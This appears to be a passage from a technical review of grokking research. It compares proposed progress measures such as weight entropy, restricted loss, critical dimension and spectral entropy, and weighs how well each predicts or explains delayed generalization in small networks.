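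The only evidence from text is one figure, which shows an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, learning to classify IMDb film reviews over a few thousand steps. Golechha rescales all the measures to fit on one axis and concludes that they can be used to "study and predict generalization". The figure contains no prediction, such as a value of some measure at which test accuracy should start to rise. The weight norm also falls in this run, so the run can't show that the new measures work better than the norm.

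### Anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin tested the three measures most directly, in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and an extended 2026 paper. Their MNIST run without weight decay used nearly the same setup as Golechha's, with mean squared error and half the learning rate, but continued for 10 million steps, a hundred times as long. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late collapse anti-grokking.

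Prakash and Martin (2026) describe anti-grokking as previously unreported, although *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) had already shown test accuracy slowly declining after grokking in a network trained on digits. They also say that accuracy falls "back to chance", which overstates the decline. Chance is 10% for ten digits and below 1% for addition modulo 113, where a transformer's average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%.

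All three of Golechha's measures changed during memorization and grokking, as Golechha had reported, but none clearly signalled the collapse:

- Activation sparsity dipped slightly around peak test accuracy and then went on rising. A similar dip appeared in a control run with weight decay of 0.01, where test accuracy slipped a little and then held steady.
- Absolute weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, although Golechha had taken a sharp fall as a sign of generalization. The scale formula predicts a fall here too, because without weight decay the norm kept growing.
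- Approximate local circuit complexity stayed low throughout, apart from some noise at the end.

Entropy and circuit complexity stayed low or fell further while the network lost half of its test accuracy, which counts against using low values to judge how well a network generalizes when there is no test data. Golechha never claimed that the measures could detect a later collapse in accuracy, and stopped training long before one could occur.

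Prakash and Martin propose two alternatives, both of which need only the weights. One is an exponent, α, which describes how quickly the large eigenvalues of a layer's correlation matrix (WᵀW, suitably scaled) thin out. According to the theory they use, values above 5 or 6 indicate nearly random weights, 2 is ideal, and values below 2 indicate overfitting. The other is a count of "correlation traps". They shuffle a layer's weights at random and look for eigenvalues that are still too large for a random matrix. A few extremely large weights can cause these.

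| | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST: α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST: traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST: traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition: average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

α distinguishes all three phases on MNIST, and the 2025 paper presented it as the only measure that could. It fails to do so on modular addition because it returns almost to its pre-grokking value during the collapse. The 2026 paper therefore uses traps as the main signal and α as a secondary one. The evidence on traps is also mixed. The 2025 paper lists one trap in each MNIST layer at peak test accuracy, while the 2026 paper lists none. Traps also appeared late in the run with weight decay, where test accuracy stayed high, so their presence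 alone does not show that a network has collapsed.

Prakash and Martin acknowledge that α depends heavily on where the fit to the large eigenvalues begins, that some well-trained networks have values far above 2, and that they don't fully understand why. Martin helped create the theory behind α and the traps and develops WeightWatcher, the software that computes both, so a replication by another group would be especially useful.

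## Comparison with the progress measures of Nanda et al.

Golechha's title echoes *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, but the two papers derive their measures differently. Golechha chose general properties of weights and activations that seemed likely to accompany generalization. Nanda and colleagues first worked out how a trained network computes its answers, then tracked how much of that computation was present throughout training.

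### How the network adds

Nanda et al. trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. Each step used all the training examples, so a step is the same as an epoch (one pass through the training data). The network fitted its training data early and generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

The method it learned treats addition as rotation. Picture the numbers 0 to 112 placed around a circle, with number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the sequence winds around the circle. The network then takes three steps:

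1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. It combines these using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five "key frequencies" (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

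Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, removing parts of the network's computation to see the effect. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was slightly harmful noise.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda et al. turned these ablations into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in its logits. It falls as the rotation method starts to give correct answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key frequencies affects them little. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the rotation method even for examples it has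 already memorized.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for adding by rotation forms while test loss is flat. Test loss drops suddenly later, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

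Nanda and colleagues also plotted the sum of squared weights, as one more curve beside the others. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and they concluded that weight decay probably drives both phases. In a run without weight decay, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. They also report that weaker decay delayed grokking. (An appendix gives the times the other way round, with 3,000 epochs at a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at a decay of 3, apparently by mistake.)

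Nanda and colleagues' networks needed some form of regularization to grok, but all three seeds grokked when dropout at a rate of 0.2 or 0.5 replaced weight decay. An L1 penalty did not produce grokking, although Notsawo and colleagues later produced it with one on addition modulo 97. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Nanda and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 10 and 100, while Lin and Wang used 0.000005 when they repeated Notsawo and colleagues' setup in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026).

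### Golechha's measures against the criteria

Nanda and colleagues describe hidden progress measures as metrics that precede a sudden transition, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly than it does. Golechha cites their paper but does not check the three new measures against these criteria.

Activation sparsity is the only measure that clearly changes before the network generalizes, since it levels off just before test accuracy rises. Absolute weight entropy falls only as the network generalizes. Golechha does not say whether approximate local circuit complexity starts to fall before test accuracy rises or at the same time.

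A smooth measure would change gradually during the long wait before generalization, tracking the network's progress. Sparsity is flat at the end of the wait, when such a measure would be most useful. Entropy is flat and then drops, much like test loss, at least on Golechha's logarithmic time axis. Golechha does not describe the shape of the circuit complexity curve.

None of the three measures has an established causal link to grokking. Golechha did not manipulate them directly and suggests adding them to the loss as future work. The closest thing to an intervention is the training run with dropout, in which generalization was not delayed. But Nanda and colleagues' networks still grokked with dropout, and seemed to take much longer than with weight decay. The comparison is imperfect because Golechha added dropout to weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used dropout instead of weight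 decay. Still, training a network to tolerate missing parts evidently does not always remove the delay.

Restricted and excluded loss do better on timing and smoothness, but the causal evidence for them is also incomplete. The ablations show that the finished network depends on the key frequencies, but not that strengthening those frequencies earlier in training would make the network generalize sooner. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures also don't predict when grokking will happen. Both measures require knowing the key frequencies, which the researchers identify from the finished network. For excluded loss, they can avoid this requirement by computing it separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value, which they report gives similar curves.

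### A known mechanism or a general statistic

Nanda and colleagues' work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. Their measures require an unusually complete explanation of this kind. Nobody has a comparable account of how Golechha's network recognizes digits, so there are no key frequencies to keep or remove, and restricted loss has no obvious equivalent. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures applied only to small networks on one task, and that larger models would probably need task-independent measures.

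Golechha's measures are task-independent, so researchers can compute them for almost any classifier without knowing what algorithm it uses. But changes in them are hard to interpret. A fall in Nanda et al.'s restricted loss means that a particular method of addition has improved, whereas a fall in absolute weight entropy may mean that the weights are more concentrated or only that their size has changed. Golechha's measures also don't identify any component that researchers could remove to test whether generalization depends on it.

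Computing circuit complexity involves removing weights at random, so it measures how fragile the whole network is and doesn't identify which computation matters. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) sorts existing measures into those based on frequencies, like Nanda and colleagues', and those based on local complexity, which come from partitioning a network's input space into regions where it behaves linearly. Golechha presents circuit complexity as an alternative to the second kind that takes little compute, but does not compare the two on the same network.

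Nanda and colleagues suggested combining the approaches by developing task-independent measures on small networks that researchers already understand, then applying them to large ones. Golechha skipped the first step. Computing the three measures on the modular addition transformer would show whether any of them changes during circuit formation, when the network is improving internally but test loss is flat.

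Mechanistic interpretability has since moved on to much larger models. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers could extract features (internal patterns with a recognizable meaning) from models with billions of parameters. The survey includes the study of how models learn among the field's six research orientations, but it also lists incompleteness and scalability as open problems. Measures that don't require a full explanation of the network are therefore still useful, if they have been validated.

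### Separating the representation from the final layer

Chou and colleagues developed task-independent measures that come closer to describing what happens inside a network. They split the network into an encoder, which produces the hidden representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns it into an answer. Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. To compute it, they group the hidden vectors by correct label, project them onto a random space with fewer dimensions, and find the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower number means the groups are more robustly separated.

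They applied this to modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations, averaging over three seeds. Across all combinations of task and architecture, roughly 20–80% of the fall in critical dimension on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. The encoder was therefore improving while test accuracy appeared to stand still, which agrees with Nanda and colleagues' view that circuits form gradually.

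Another measure tests whether updates to the readout favour the training examples over the test examples. This bias was typically largest after training accuracy reached 100% but before grokking began, and it was much smaller in control runs that did not grok. Together, the measures suggest that the readout fits the training data before the encoder learns features that generalize.

This is more informative than a single statistic such as sparsity, because it locates the problem in one part of the network. It can also distinguish different kinds of delayed generalization. On the MNIST setup that Golechha used, the critical dimension rose before grokking, the opposite of what happened on the algorithmic tasks. Chou and colleagues call their measures "diagnostic" and do not claim that the measures cause grokking. They changed the training recipe and observed how the measures changed, but did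 not manipulate the critical dimension directly.

### Intervening on spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to establish a causal link by intervening on their measure. They take the vectors that enter the final layer and calculate how much these vary along each principal direction. If p_k is the share of the total variance along direction k, and d is the number of directions, the spectral entropy is

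−Σ p_k log p_k / log d.

It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when all of the variance lies along one direction. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change it, so it avoids the scale problem of Golechha's entropy.

In ten transformers learning addition modulo 97, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. The value at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some runs grokked while still above 0.609, which Truong and colleagues describe as a threshold that every run crosses before it generalizes. The reported lead of 1,020 steps refers to a different event, a drop of more than 0.05 within five successive measurements. That drop came before grokking in all ten addition runs, but in only five of ten runs on a permutation task.

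For the intervention, they replaced each example's vector during training with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's. The average time to grok rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs, 28 of 30 networks grokked, after 22,664 steps on average. They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the weight norm, is the main driver of generalization.

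The norm-matched runs show that a different norm did not cause this delay, but they don't show that entropy did. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the intervention does not directly hold the entropy up. If the two mixed examples are unrelated, as they should be in a shuffled batch, mixing multiplies the variance along every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p_k and the entropy stay the same. Mixing does add irrelevant information to every example, which could slow learning and thereby delay both the fall in entropy and generalization.

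Truong and colleagues compared spectral entropy with a known mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues had recommended. In five runs, they recorded how closely the main directions of the representation matched the waves used in adding by rotation. Before grokking, the match grew as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82. This is not conclusive, because two quantities that both drift steadily over time tend to correlate, but Golechha's measures have had no such check. Spectral entropy also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, where the match stayed close to zero, so a fall in entropy alone is not a reliable sign of generalization.

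They also used the entropy to forecast when a network would grok, which Nanda and colleagues could not do. Their formula explained about half of the variation in the time left before grokking, compared with 7% for a formula based on the weight norm. The forecasts were still rough, with a 95% interval of about 6,000 steps either way.

### Do the measures give advance warning?

Even a measure based on the correct rule may give little warning. Lin and Wang trained networks to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct answers for all 2,304 pairs form a checkerboard when laid out in a grid. Lin and Wang used this pattern to define a restricted loss that keeps only the checkerboard part of the output and the average.

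In four runs that clearly grokked, the restricted loss began to fall after thousands of epochs, only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Two measures modelled on Barak and colleagues' work did no better. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early, and the checkerboard pattern remained almost absent from the last hidden layer until the network generalized. Lin and Wang did not test Golechha's measures.

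The network may still have made progress that these measures missed. To compare two numbers, it could first learn whether each one is even, which would not show up as a checkerboard. Lin and Wang identify the patterns for each number separately, but report results only for the combined pattern.

They did find an earlier change by varying weight decay during training. At many points between memorization and generalization, they raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, then restored it and recorded when the network generalized. Early in this period, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Later, larger increases reliably led to earlier generalization, and larger decreases delayed it. In the main parity task, this pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, while the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization. Weight decay can therefore affect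 the timing of grokking well before the total norm shows a clear trend.

This method is impractical as a warning system because one run required 3,310 additional training runs, and each result was available only after the network had generalized. The parity runs were also unusual, since only 105 of 1,000 networks met the criteria for a long wait followed by a sharp improvement. But the experiment tests how training responds to a deliberate change, which neither Golechha's curves nor a restricted loss computed from saved weights can do.
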